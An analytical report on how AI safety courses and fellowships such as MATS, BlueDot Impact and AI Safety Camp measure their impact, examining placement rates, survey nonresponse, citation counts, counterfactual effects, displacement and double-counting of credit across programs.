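# Do AI safety courses and fellowships work? Published outcomes and how programs measure their impact

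## What are these programs for, and what do they measure?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alongside universities, small organizations train people for this work through courses, bootcamps and research fellowships that usually cost participants little or nothing. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 of these programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None was older than AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018. She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into them.

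Introductory courses require the smallest commitment. BlueDot Impact, which counts more than 10,000 alumni, teaches online in small groups. Each of its courses takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people start with a general course on where AI is heading and then specialize, for instance in technical safety or governance.

A bootcamp condenses its teaching into several days. ML4Good (2026) houses and feeds about 20 people for eight days and teaches them full-time, in either a technical track or a governance and strategy track. It looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and want to reach a fellowship or a job sooner.

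In a mentored research fellowship, participants do research under an established researcher, often one from an AI company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The best-known example is MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. Its summer 2027 cohort runs for about twelve weeks, and each fellow gets a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing power, and free housing and food. Terms vary by cohort, and the autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month. According to MATS, about three-quarters of fellows have gone on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so many spend most of a year in the program.

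### From admission to reduced risk

All of these programs admit able people and teach or mentor them, expecting that they will then produce research or take jobs in the field and that this work will make a catastrophe from AI less likely. MATS expects its alumni to join existing safety organizations, found new ones or do research independently. BlueDot describes its purpose more broadly, as getting more people with the right motivation, skills and knowledge to work on the problem.

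The programs differ in how much they rely on selecting people and how much on teaching them. BlueDot offered places on its 2022 course in alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) to 342 of 450 applicants, according to *2022 AI Alignment course impact*. ML4Good picks about 20 people from the 130 to 150 who typically apply to a camp. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants. A course that takes three in four applicants has to get its results mostly from teaching, whereas a fellowship that takes one in eighteen has already picked people likely to do well, which complicates any later measurement of the fellowship's effect on them.

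### Ratings, attendance and skill

The easiest thing to measure is whether participants liked the program. MATS asked the scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort how likely they were to recommend it to a friend or colleague, and the average answer was 9.2 out of 10. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of people answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below, was +74. Surveys like this help staff run the next cohort. When just over half of the same scholars said they wanted fewer of the weekly strategy discussions, MATS decided to make the discussions optional. But satisfaction scores don't measure whether the program changed scholars' careers, since someone who enjoyed the housing, company and mentoring may give a 10 and then return to her previous job.

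Attendance and completion are firmer measures, since they record what people did. In 2022 BlueDot did not know who came to which session, but it has since built a system that logs attendance. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 50% of participants in that course completed a project, up from 36% in the March course. Judges rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, so 28% of all participants submitted a high-quality project, up from 15% in March. Attendance at session 8 fell from 71% to 67%, possibly because BlueDot had added a week to the course. These figures don't show whether the June course did more good than the March one.

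Jones says BlueDot used such proxies because most graduates need further training before they can contribute much. Even if the staff could tell exactly which graduates were helping with the problem and how much the course had contributed, they would have to wait a long time for the answer.

A program can also ask people how much they learned. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort rated their own improvement at 1.5 points out of ten for technical depth, 1.9 for breadth of knowledge and 1.4 for research taste (judging which questions are worth pursuing). Nobody checked these ratings against a test, and the scholars' idea of what a 7 means may have shifted as they learned. MATS also asked mentors, who evaluated 56 scholars. They thought that 77% of them could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year and that 41% could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company.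 Mentors know the work far better than outsiders do, but these were forecasts, and the mentors had chosen the scholars themselves. At BlueDot, Jones used interviews and project submissions to assess the June 2024 course, and judged it "okay, but not excellent" at building motivation and skills, and better at conveying knowledge.

### Papers, jobs and what would have happened anyway

Papers are the first result that an outsider can inspect, but counting them takes care. "Publication" may cover anything from a conference paper to a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the field's work appears. Posts were the most common type in the 2024 alumni survey by MATS. Credit is also hard to assign. Some mentors give their fellows a topic, so a fellow's paper may carry out an idea that the mentor would have pursued alone. Mentoring also takes time from the mentor's own research, and 95%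 of the winter 2023–24 mentors said that an extra scholar would have slowed their own projects. A full account would subtract the papers that mentors would otherwise have written.

Most programs focus on jobs. A placement rate is the share of a defined group of alumni who hold a certain kind of job at a set time. A program can report a higher rate without placing more people by counting only the alumni who answered a survey, or only those who applied for jobs. Two programs can also count the same hire if that person attended both. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and found that 139 of the alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

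Even an accurate placement rate doesn't measure how much the program contributed. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, a safety organization might hire a software engineer eight months after she finishes a fellowship. If she would otherwise have stayed at her old company for good, the fellowship has added a researcher to the field. If she was already so able and determined that the same organization would have hired her in the same month anyway, her job is a selection effect: a good outcome that arises because the program admitted someone who would have done well regardless. If she would have been hired a year later without the fellowship, the effect is acceleration, and the program added only one year of her work.

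Lena's effect on the field also depends on whom the employer would have hired instead. If the runner-up, Omar, would have done the job just as well, Lena has displaced him, and the field is no larger unless he finds other safety work that would otherwise have gone undone. If Omar would have been somewhat worse at the job, the employer has gained the difference in their performance. Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth of the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the role, but the program counts Lena as one placement in every case.

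Programs differ in which of these effects they aim for. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and does not aim for every hire to be one that would never have happened without the program. A program with that goal would measure how much sooner its participants start safety careers. A course that recruits people who had never considered the field needs evidence that they would have stayed out of it without the course.

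The last link in the chain is the reduction in risk, which nobody observes directly. Kidd makes this point himself, and says the measures earlier in the chain might be highly misleading. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. People in the field seriously disagree about whether it has been good or bad for safety. If a program's alumni published widely on such a technique and found good jobs developing it, every figure the program reports would rise, but counting papers and jobs would not show whether their work had made the world safer.

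### How programs collect outcomes

Most evidence about alumni comes from surveys, and the usual weakness is that many people don't answer. MATS's 2024 survey got responses from 72 alumni, 46% of those surveyed. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* shows how much missing answers can affect a result. Of 24 alumni who answered, 4 (17%) said that the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research. If everyone who didn't answer would have said no, the share would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%. The true share is probably somewhere between the two, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

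The alumni who answer surveys are also unlikely to be a random sample. In its analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, and it treats the answers as an upper bound on the program's impact. MATS also describes alumni's statements about what the program did for them as subjective. Alumni who say they would not be in the field without a fellowship are guessing at what would have happened otherwise.

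Searching public profiles doesn't require alumni to reply. Clay built his dataset from LinkedIn, so it covers only alumni who listed their fellowship there. People who left the field have less reason to list it, which would push the results upward. The researcher must also decide from a job title whether someone works in AI safety. Clay used AI tools and his own judgment for this. When a reader of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* asked how he defined AI safety work, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He therefore presents his employment figures as a rough indication.

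Programs can also keep their own records, starting with the application form, which is the only source that shows where people stood before the program. In a small cohort, staff can find out what happened to nearly everyone, including those with disappointing results. For example, MATS reported that 17% of the 36 scholars in one 2024 extension had not found employment within five months. A check that early can miss good results because, according to Kidd, MATS's most important outcomes usually come 6 to 18 months after the program.

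A program's tracking of its own outcomes can be biased, because the people who classify the outcomes have an interest in them. For its 2022 course, BlueDot Impact compared each person's application with a later web search and answers to an alumni survey. Staff then sorted the alumni working in the field into those who probably wouldn't be there without the course and those who got there sooner because of it. The applications showed what people had planned in 2022, which a survey two years later could not have recovered reliably. But the sorting still depended on BlueDot's judgment of its own course.

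### Who uses the figures

Program staff use retrospectives and alumni surveys to decide what to change. BlueDot's 2024 retrospective is mostly a list of things to fix, from the wording of advertisements to a weak second session. MATS studied its alumni survey as part of a larger effort to redesign how it admits fellows.

The later measures matter more to funders. The largest funder appears to be Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its capacity-building team, which tries to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a team member. That sum covers much more than the programs in Thomas-Walters's estimate, because the team funds university groups and conferences as well as MATS and BlueDot.

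In 2023 the team also surveyed 329 people who worked on such risks, or seemed likely to, asking for the four strongest influences on their careers, and 60% named something that the team was funding. According to the essay, the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of recruiting, and people may have had its grantees in mind because the funder was asking. The survey also started from people already in or near the field, so it could not count those who went through the same programs and then did something else.

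Applicants have the least information. A career adviser wrote in reply to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that advisees often ask whether fellowships are an effective way into the field. Much of what applicants can find comes from recruitment pages. MATS listed its alumni's papers, citations and employment beside the stipend in its call for summer 2026 applications. BlueDot Impact promises a fast route into an AI safety career on its home page and gives the share of graduates who "land impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't explain there what makes a role impactful.

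## What do the published figures say about alumni?

Published placement rates range from 25% to 90%. BlueDot Impact gives the lowest, for graduates who take "impactful roles" soon after a course. The highest comes from LASR Labs, a London program in which teams of three or four people write a paper over 13 weeks. The rates for MATS are between 61% and 80%, and Christopher Clay's estimate for nine fellowships combined is about 80%. But the programs count different outcomes among different groups, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better program.

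| Source | Share | Of whom | Outcome counted | Date of figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 78% | 72 survey respondents from the first four cohorts | Alignment or control work, or independent alignment research | Early to mid 2024 | Survey, 46% response rate |
| MATS | 61% | 18 respondents among 36 scholars in the spring 2024 extension | Full-time AI safety work | December 2024 | Survey and interviews |
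| MATS | About 80% | "Alumni" | Direct work in AI safety or security | Around January 2026 | Not stated |
| MATS | 75% | Alumni who graduated before 2026 | Work in AI safety or security | August 2026 | Not stated |
| BlueDot Impact | 36% | 342 people offered a place in 2022 | Roughly full-time AI safety work | 2024 | Web search and survey |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% | "Graduates" | "Impactful roles" within six months | November 2026 | Not stated |
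| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | About 80% | Alumni with LinkedIn profiles, from a set of 647 | AI safety work | By February 2026 | Quick judgment from profiles |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni of earlier cohorts | Having "gone on to work" in AI safety or security | 2026 | Not stated |

### The 2024 MATS survey

The most detailed of these figures come from a survey that MATS ran in early to mid 2024 and published that September. It covered the first four cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 people who answered, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals). Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently, which brings the total to the 78%. "Independently" could describe both a researcher with a grant and someone between jobs.

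The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all and 85 who didn't answer. About 56 respondents (78%) were working on alignment. The share among all alumni would be 36% (56 of 157) if none of the other 85 were working on alignment, and 90% (141 of 157) if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. If half of them were, the share would be about 63%.

Of the survey's 72 respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. MATS reported that 64% accepted an offer, but that is a share of only those applicants who gave details. At most 25 respondents, or about 35% of the total, can have accepted an offer this way. The others weren't necessarily out of work, since some were doctoral students or had founded organizations.

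### From 78% to 80% to 75%

In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, advertised the same cohort on a mailing list, but applied the 80% figure to alumni who had graduated before 2025. The cutoff matters because everyone in that group had had about a year or more to find work. In mid-2026, the MATS home page still listed 80% for "alumni" with no cutoff. In August, MATS gave 75% for alumni who had graduated before 2026.

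The drop may reflect the addition of 2025 graduates, who had had less time to find jobs, or jobs may have become harder to get. MATS doesn't explain in any of these notices how it obtained the figure, so there is no way to tell. The 75% also doesn't apply to all 631 alumni whom MATS lists beside it, since some of them graduated in 2026.

The 80% figure seems high given the 2024 survey. For 80% of the first four cohorts to have been in the field at that time, about 70 of the 85 people who didn't answer would have had to be doing alignment work. That is 82%, slightly higher than the share among those who answered, even though MATS expects successful alumni to be the most likely to reply. The later figure could still be right, since it covers more cohorts, some early alumni may have found safety jobs after the survey, and "AI safety/security" is a broader category than alignment and control.

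It may also rest on better data. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS answered that it was looking up where each alumnus had ended up and would share the results separately. In 2026 Kidd said an updated impact analysis was in progress, but MATS does not appear to have released it. That September MATS advertised for someone to build a reliable system for tracking fellows' outcomes. In the notice, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS called its understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative than it should be".

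A smaller follow-up gives more detail about what people were doing. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 scholars. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and another four did some safety-related work. Three (17%) had no job. Depending on what the other 18 scholars were doing, the full-time share of the whole cohort could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

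Few of the alumni working full-time on AI safety had jobs at safety organizations. A third of the respondents were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing a PhD, while only one person (6%) worked at a technical safety organization, according to MATS's summary. MATS saw the unemployment among alumni as a partial failure to prepare them for life after the program, and proposed more career coaching and backup plans.

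### BlueDot's two figures

Unlike MATS's published rates, BlueDot Impact's figures for its 2022 alignment course include an estimate of how many people were already in the field at the start. From the application forms, staff estimated that 18 of the 342 people offered places (5%) were then working on AI safety. About two years later, they found 123 working on it roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 divided by 342 is 36%. BlueDot credits the course with bringing in about 20 of the additional 105 people and helping the rest.

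Staff had also searched for everyone online, so the count still included people who ignored the survey. The search could still have missed someone with a safety job but little online presence. The 342 also include anyone who accepted a place but stopped attending or never attended. Excluding them would probably raise the placement rate, but BlueDot had no attendance records to identify them.

The current claim is much harder to interpret. On its home page in November 2026, BlueDot Impact said that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months of finishing a course. It didn't define those roles or say how many graduates it had counted, or from which years. If the figure applied to all of its more than 10,000 alumni, at least 2,500 people would have landed such roles. Yet BlueDot says on the same page that "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot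 trained a very large part of the field, or the 25% covers a smaller set of graduates or a broader set of jobs. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity now, so some of the roles may have little to do with AI.

People from the 2022 course had about two years to find work, while those in the newer figure had six months, so the fall from 36% to 25% isn't evidence that the courses got worse.

### Other fellowships

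Clay's dataset in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the only one here that covers many programs. Of its 647 profiles, 218 came from MATS, 118 from GovAI, which works on AI governance, and the rest from seven smaller fellowships, including ERA and Pivotal. He posted the analysis by February 2026, using data from a project the previous summer. It is unlikely to date from January 2024, because only about 157 people had finished MATS by then.

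Clay found it encouraging that his 80% matched the rate MATS reports for itself, but many of his profiles were from MATS, which makes the match weaker evidence. His dataset also included current fellows, and counting them as working in AI safety would raise the rate. Two readers were surprised that the rate was so high, and Clay agreed that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships did as well as MATS.

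LASR Labs claimed in its calls for summer 2026 and the following winter that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work" in AI safety or security. Neither call gave the number of alumni. The phrase "gone on to work" would also cover someone who took a safety job and left a few months later, so it is an easier standard to meet than working in the field now.

Talos, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, has published both numbers behind its 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni). But Talos also arranges jobs, and in an appeal for its 2026 budget it told donors that €20,000 would pay for one six-month junior placement. If the 58 include people in such placements, the rate partly measures how many posts Talos could fund, and readers would also need to know how many fellows stayed in policy after the funding ended.

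Bootcamp alumni may go on to another program. ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills needed for technical safety research. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* records seven people who went directly between ARENA and MATS, and thirteen who went directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time mentored research program. These counts show that people combine programs, but they don't give a placement rate without the number of ARENA alumni.

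### What counts as an AI safety job?

Some alumni are hard to classify. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had returned to a PhD and was trying to build a project on an idea from the fellowship. Another had a postdoc on something other than alignment and thought about alignment research in their spare time. Counting only paid jobs at safety organizations would exclude both, while a looser definition might include them. Alumni who go on to another fellowship are also hard to classify, since that is a different result from a permanent job. In Clay's data, 11% of fellows did another one afterwards. A commenter thought this reasonable, since a fellowship pays for a career change and some people need six months for that instead of three.

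The sharpest disagreement is about jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In the MATS survey, members of these companies' safety teams generally chose "alignment/control", so they count toward the 78%. One respondent was about to join Anthropic and hoped to inform safety policies there and in government. MATS treats such jobs as a goal. In its review of the 2024 extension, MATS noted that most scholars wanted to join a frontier lab, but it had found no clear case of a scholar who planned to join one and then did. MATS invites alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" to apply for its new Residency, which employs researchers for 6 to 24 months.

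A reader of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* disagreed, describing the labs as the companies "creating the risks". The reader asked how many alumni worked at each lab and in what roles, because that could determine whether a program did more good than harm. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He didn't say whether he counted them in the 80%. If he did, excluding them would lower the rate to about 75%.

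Part of this dispute is about how AI can be made safe. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that most of the field's resources go into the broad strategy of building AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up AI development in general. Opponents believe that any system strong enough to help would already be dangerous. People who accept the strategy have good reason to want safety researchers inside the labs, where the most capable systems are, while those who reject it may think that even a safety team helps a lab continue something it should stop.

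A lab job outside the safety team is harder to count as a success for a safety program, though it may give someone skills to use in safety work later. MATS made this distinction in its extension follow-up, leaving one respondent who was gaining experience in industry out of the 61%. It would help if every program published separate numbers for safety teams at labs, other jobs at labs, nonprofits, government, PhDs and independent research. Readers who disagree about whether to count lab jobs could then work out their own totals.

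When a category contains only a few people, small corrections can change its percentage a lot, even if the category is clear. MATS first reported that five survey respondents, or 7%, worked on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). It then found that two of them hadn't completed the program in the period it was studying, and that two others had answered after the cutoff for its statistics. The corrected figure was 1.4%, or one person in 72. Adding back the two late respondents would make it 4.1%, but MATS considered that misleading because it had left out other late answers too.

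### Papers and citations

Around January 2026, MATS credited its 446 fellows with more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations, and Dhan reported 7,800 citations for the same number of papers. These totals show that fellows have contributed to research that other people use, but they are much weaker evidence of what a typical fellow achieves.

MATS also gave an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of the 150 papers had at least 37 citations each and the other 113 had no more than 37 each. The papers had 7,400 citations in total, an average of 49 each, so at least those 113, or three-quarters, fell below the average. The top 37 received at least 43% of all citations, and probably far more, since that minimum assumes that every other paper had exactly 37.

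Papers also keep gaining citations after a cohort has left. By August 2026 MATS listed more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations, so citations had more than doubled while the number of papers had risen by about 40%. To account for the whole increase, the 65 or so additional papers would have needed an average of about 140 citations each within months. Older papers probably account for much of the increase, and the total could have doubled even if recent cohorts were no better than earlier ones.

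MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned working analysis from May 2026, shows how much time matters, though its numbers are provisional. Among fellows whose last cohort was 6.0, 26 of 42 had at least one publication after about two years. In cohort 9.0, 12 of 87 did after about six months. Fellows who continued from cohort 6.0 into its extension had the highest publication rate, at 31 of 33. They had more time and support than the others, but they had also been good enough to get into the extension.

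MATS also counts blog posts as publications in its surveys. In 2024, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly on LessWrong (45%). Because some alumni didn't respond, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 31% to 85%. After the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 75% of scholars had published something, including blog posts and code. It also reported that 57% had peer-reviewed papers, but described this in one place as a share of those who had published and in another as a share of the whole cohort. If it is a share of those who had published, only about 43% of the cohort had a peer-reviewed paper.

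Finally, fellows rarely write these papers alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which MATS features on its home page, presents a method for finding recognizable concepts inside a model. Its last author is Lee Sharkey, a MATS mentor, and readers can't tell from the author list how much of the idea or the work was his. Another featured study, which tested whether AI agents could exploit flaws in blockchain contracts, came from a joint project of MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program, so both programs can count it in their totals.

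## How much of this would have happened anyway?

A placement adds someone to AI safety only if the person needed the program to get there and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the post. Suppose 100 alumni take safety jobs, 40 of them needed the program to do so, and employers had equally good runners-up for half of those 40. The program has then added 20 people to the field, though its placement count would be 100.

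The two requirements also tend to conflict, because an outstanding researcher is hard to replace but would probably have entered the field without help, while someone who needed a lot of help may have been one of several similar candidates.

### What alumni believe

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS did not report the two answers separately. The program made the difference for about a fifth of the publications if all of these alumni chose "possibly" and that means a 25% chance, or nearly three-fifths if they all chose "probably" and that means 75%.

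The 78% can't refer to all 72 respondents, because only 68% of them had published anything. If it refers to the roughly 49 who had published, it covers about 38 people, or 53% of respondents.

Fewer alumni said MATS had sped up their work. 10% said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months, while 8% said it had made the work much better. Respondents could choose several answers, and some combinations are hard to interpret. One respondent had organized two conferences on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, and thought that probably neither would have happened without MATS. The same person also ticked both that MATS had sped the conferences up by less than six months and that it had done so by more than six months.

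A career change caused by a program isn't necessarily a good outcome. MATS also asked about negative effects, and one respondent thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another said the experience had slowed their involvement in AI safety. A third probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but wasn't sure the change was for the better.

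Sceptics find it most telling that 30% of respondents said they would have come without a stipend. People who would do a research fellowship unpaid are very motivated, so they are the most likely to have reached the field by some other route. On this reading, MATS is good at finding such people and takes credit for what they would have done anyway.

The 30% figure is a reason to suspect selection, but not proof of it. Without the stipend, fellows would still have had free housing, food, an office and a mentor. When MATS asked some earlier alumni why they would have accepted so little, they mentioned savings, other funding and jobs to return to, which have little to do with whether they could have entered the field alone. They also answered after learning how valuable the program had been. Most importantly, someone willing to work unpaid would still need to find a mentor.

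MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have been doing that winter if the program hadn't existed. Of those who answered, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said the same with a mentor, so up to 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway. Another 21% would have worked at a tech company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. One scholar's alternative was Astra, a competing fellowship. These answers cover only one winter, and someone who would have spent it at a tech company might still have moved into safety the following year.

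Founders make the boldest claims about a program's impact. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without it. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training, was more cautious. He thought something like his research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Founders know where they met their colleagues and when they settled on an idea, so their accounts deserve more weight than a guess about a job application. But these accounts leave out the organizations that people would have started if they had spent those months elsewhere.

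### BlueDot's 20 people

BlueDot Impact had a record of participants' plans from before its 2022 course. It put the cost at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for the 342 places. Two years later, 105 more of those people were working on AI safety than at the start, which comes to about £1,430 each. But BlueDot credits the course with bringing in only 20 of them, which raises the cost to about £7,500 each. If half of the 20 took posts that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, each real addition to the field cost about £15,000. The half is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has measured displacement among these alumni.

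The application form asked for a CV, experience in AI safety and career plans. Of the 105 people, 85 wrote that they wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or had no plans. BlueDot compared those 20 people's plans with their later careers and concluded that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but its summary credits the course with all 20. If "most" means 15, the cost rises to about £10,000 per person.

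The figure of 20 may be too high. All of them had applied for a course on alignment, so they had some interest in the subject even if they weren't planning a career in it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between their applications and BlueDot's count, and may have drawn some of them into the field.

It could also be too low. Many people never carry out tentative plans, and applicants have a reason to sound committed. If one in five of the 85 would have given up without the course, BlueDot brought in 17 more people, and the cost falls to about £4,100 each.

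### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) also tried to count people who would not otherwise have joined the field. The camp puts people into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Only 24 alumni answered a survey, so Holton and Yagudin also traced the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three were held online, and enough time had passed for participants' later work to have appeared.

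They found 21 people (20.8%) who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterward, not counting the camp project or anything that followed from it. Removing everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. From this they estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp.

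To estimate the cost per new researcher, they assumed 100 participants a year and used the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. This gave a range of $6,000 to $60,000. The summary gives $12,000 to $30,000, which leaves out the most optimistic and most pessimistic cases. For comparison, they calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, was paying about $53,000 a year to people training themselves for safety work.

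Holton and Yagudin warn that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who start publishing afterward might have done so without it. Excluding experienced researchers only partly solves this, because the count still includes beginners who would have started publishing anyway and now omits machine learning researchers whom the camp persuaded to work on safety. The sample is also small, with eight cases among 101 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 15%, even if the assessors classified everyone correctly.

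The assessors also had ties to the camp. Its organizers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research for $10,000. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp, and the assessment presents Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the directors and the organizers could comment before publication. The report does disclose the directors' ties, and it includes the unflattering 1.6% estimate from the survey. Holton wrote that he had expected almost all participants to be on their way into the field already, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

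### A model of student programs

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has tried to compare student programs using a mathematical model. The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The model weights each year of a participant's expected career by role, ability, topic, productivity, how far in the future it is and the chance that the person is still in the field. A program's estimated benefit is the total of these weighted years minus the total expected without the program.

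The center's simplest example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60, so each contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. Together they contribute 11.6 years, or 58 per million dollars. But the model assumes that without the program their research would have had no relevance to safety, so it credits the program with all 11.6 years. If they would have done half as much relevant research anyway, the result would be 29 years per million dollars.

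For real programs, the model gives 340 research years per million dollars for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university, 19 for the center's own summer course and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, which was for high school students. Budgets can come from accounts, but most of the other inputs are judgments by the center's staff and people who run programs. These include how many participants would become researchers with and without each program, and how much more one topic matters than another. They also counted a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. The center calls its assumptions first guesses, and calculates that switching between two reasonable views about which topics matter could change a result by a factor of 1,000.

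In a discussion below the AI Safety Camp assessment, an estimate of the camp's impact fell by more than three-quarters without any new information about participants. Holton first calculated that the camp produced 333 research years per million dollars, assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and did the equivalent of ten years' work. Joel Becker replied that the center's model gives engineers very little weight and discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so that even an endless career is worth only five years of work today. Holton cut his estimate to about 75 and noted that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that figure.

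### Would someone else have filled the post?

Only the employer knows how good the runner-up was, and programs have published almost nothing from employers about this. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours comes closest, reporting 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. Those employers may still have had other candidates who were just as good.

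Without direct evidence, we can ask whether the field is short of the kind of people that programs train. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations often can't take on more juniors even when they have the money. Many talented juniors can't find a place. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026.

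This suggests displacement is common among junior researchers. If an organization can supervise two new people and has ten good applicants, training an eleventh won't create a third position. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it.

But the same interviews suggest that some programs could still add people to the field. Supervisors have so little time that organizations look for researchers who can work independently from the start, and would rather hire no one than take a risk. A fellowship that gets someone to that level may fill a post that would have stayed empty, so its effect depends a lot on how good participants are when they leave. The interviews provide only impressions, mostly about technical work, and MATS interviewed fewer people in governance. Senior operations staff, grantmakers and people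 who can run training programs also seem to be in short supply, so a program that produced them would probably cause less displacement.

If Omar loses a job to Lena and takes one at another safety organization, he may displace someone else there. The field ultimately loses the person at the end of this chain who finds no safety job, and that person may be a much weaker candidate than Lena. A reader of Holton and Yagudin similarly argued that an excellent new grant project displaces one that would only just have been funded, not the second-best project. Displacement can therefore reduce a program's effect without eliminating it.

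### One career, several programs

Even when someone would not have entered the field without help, more than one program may deserve credit. In Clay's data, 21.5% of fellows had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the programs' placements would count some careers twice. Including courses and camps increases the overlap. One commenter on the AI Safety Camp assessment had quit a job, joined the camp while taking an early version of BlueDot's course, and then gone through MATS, so all three programs can count this person.

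Programs can also count the same organization. AI Safety Camp's organizers list two founders and four employees of Apollo Research among their alumni's positions, and MATS quotes the statement that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Both may be right. Suppose someone needed both a course and a fellowship to enter the field. Each program can then truthfully claim the whole career, so one career is counted twice. If either program would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of zero because removing it alone changes nothing, even though the person would not be in the field without at least one of them.

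In his comments on the assessment, Kidd mentioned the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing such credit. It averages what each program adds across every order in which the programs could have come. If a career required both of two programs, whichever came second adds the whole career, and if either would have been enough, whichever came first does. Each program gets half the credit in both cases, and the shares always add up to one career. But using the method for real careers would require knowing what would have happened with each possible combination of programs, which is even more than programs need to know to measure their own counterfactual impact.

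Kidd suggested judging each program by how well it does its own part. MATS, for instance, would be judged by how well it turns people who understand the problem into people who can attract funding or get hired. Linda Linsefors, an organizer of AI Safety Camp, rejected this because people don't move through programs in a fixed order. One of the camp's research leads had come back the following year as an ordinary participant.

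### Speed, screening and new organizations

Counting only the people who wouldn't have entered the field without a program misses some of the good that programs do. MATS mainly aims to accelerate its fellows, and Kidd said that without it they would apply for funding, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Linsefors agreed that this was true of MATS but said it wasn't true of her own program, whose participants are at very different stages.

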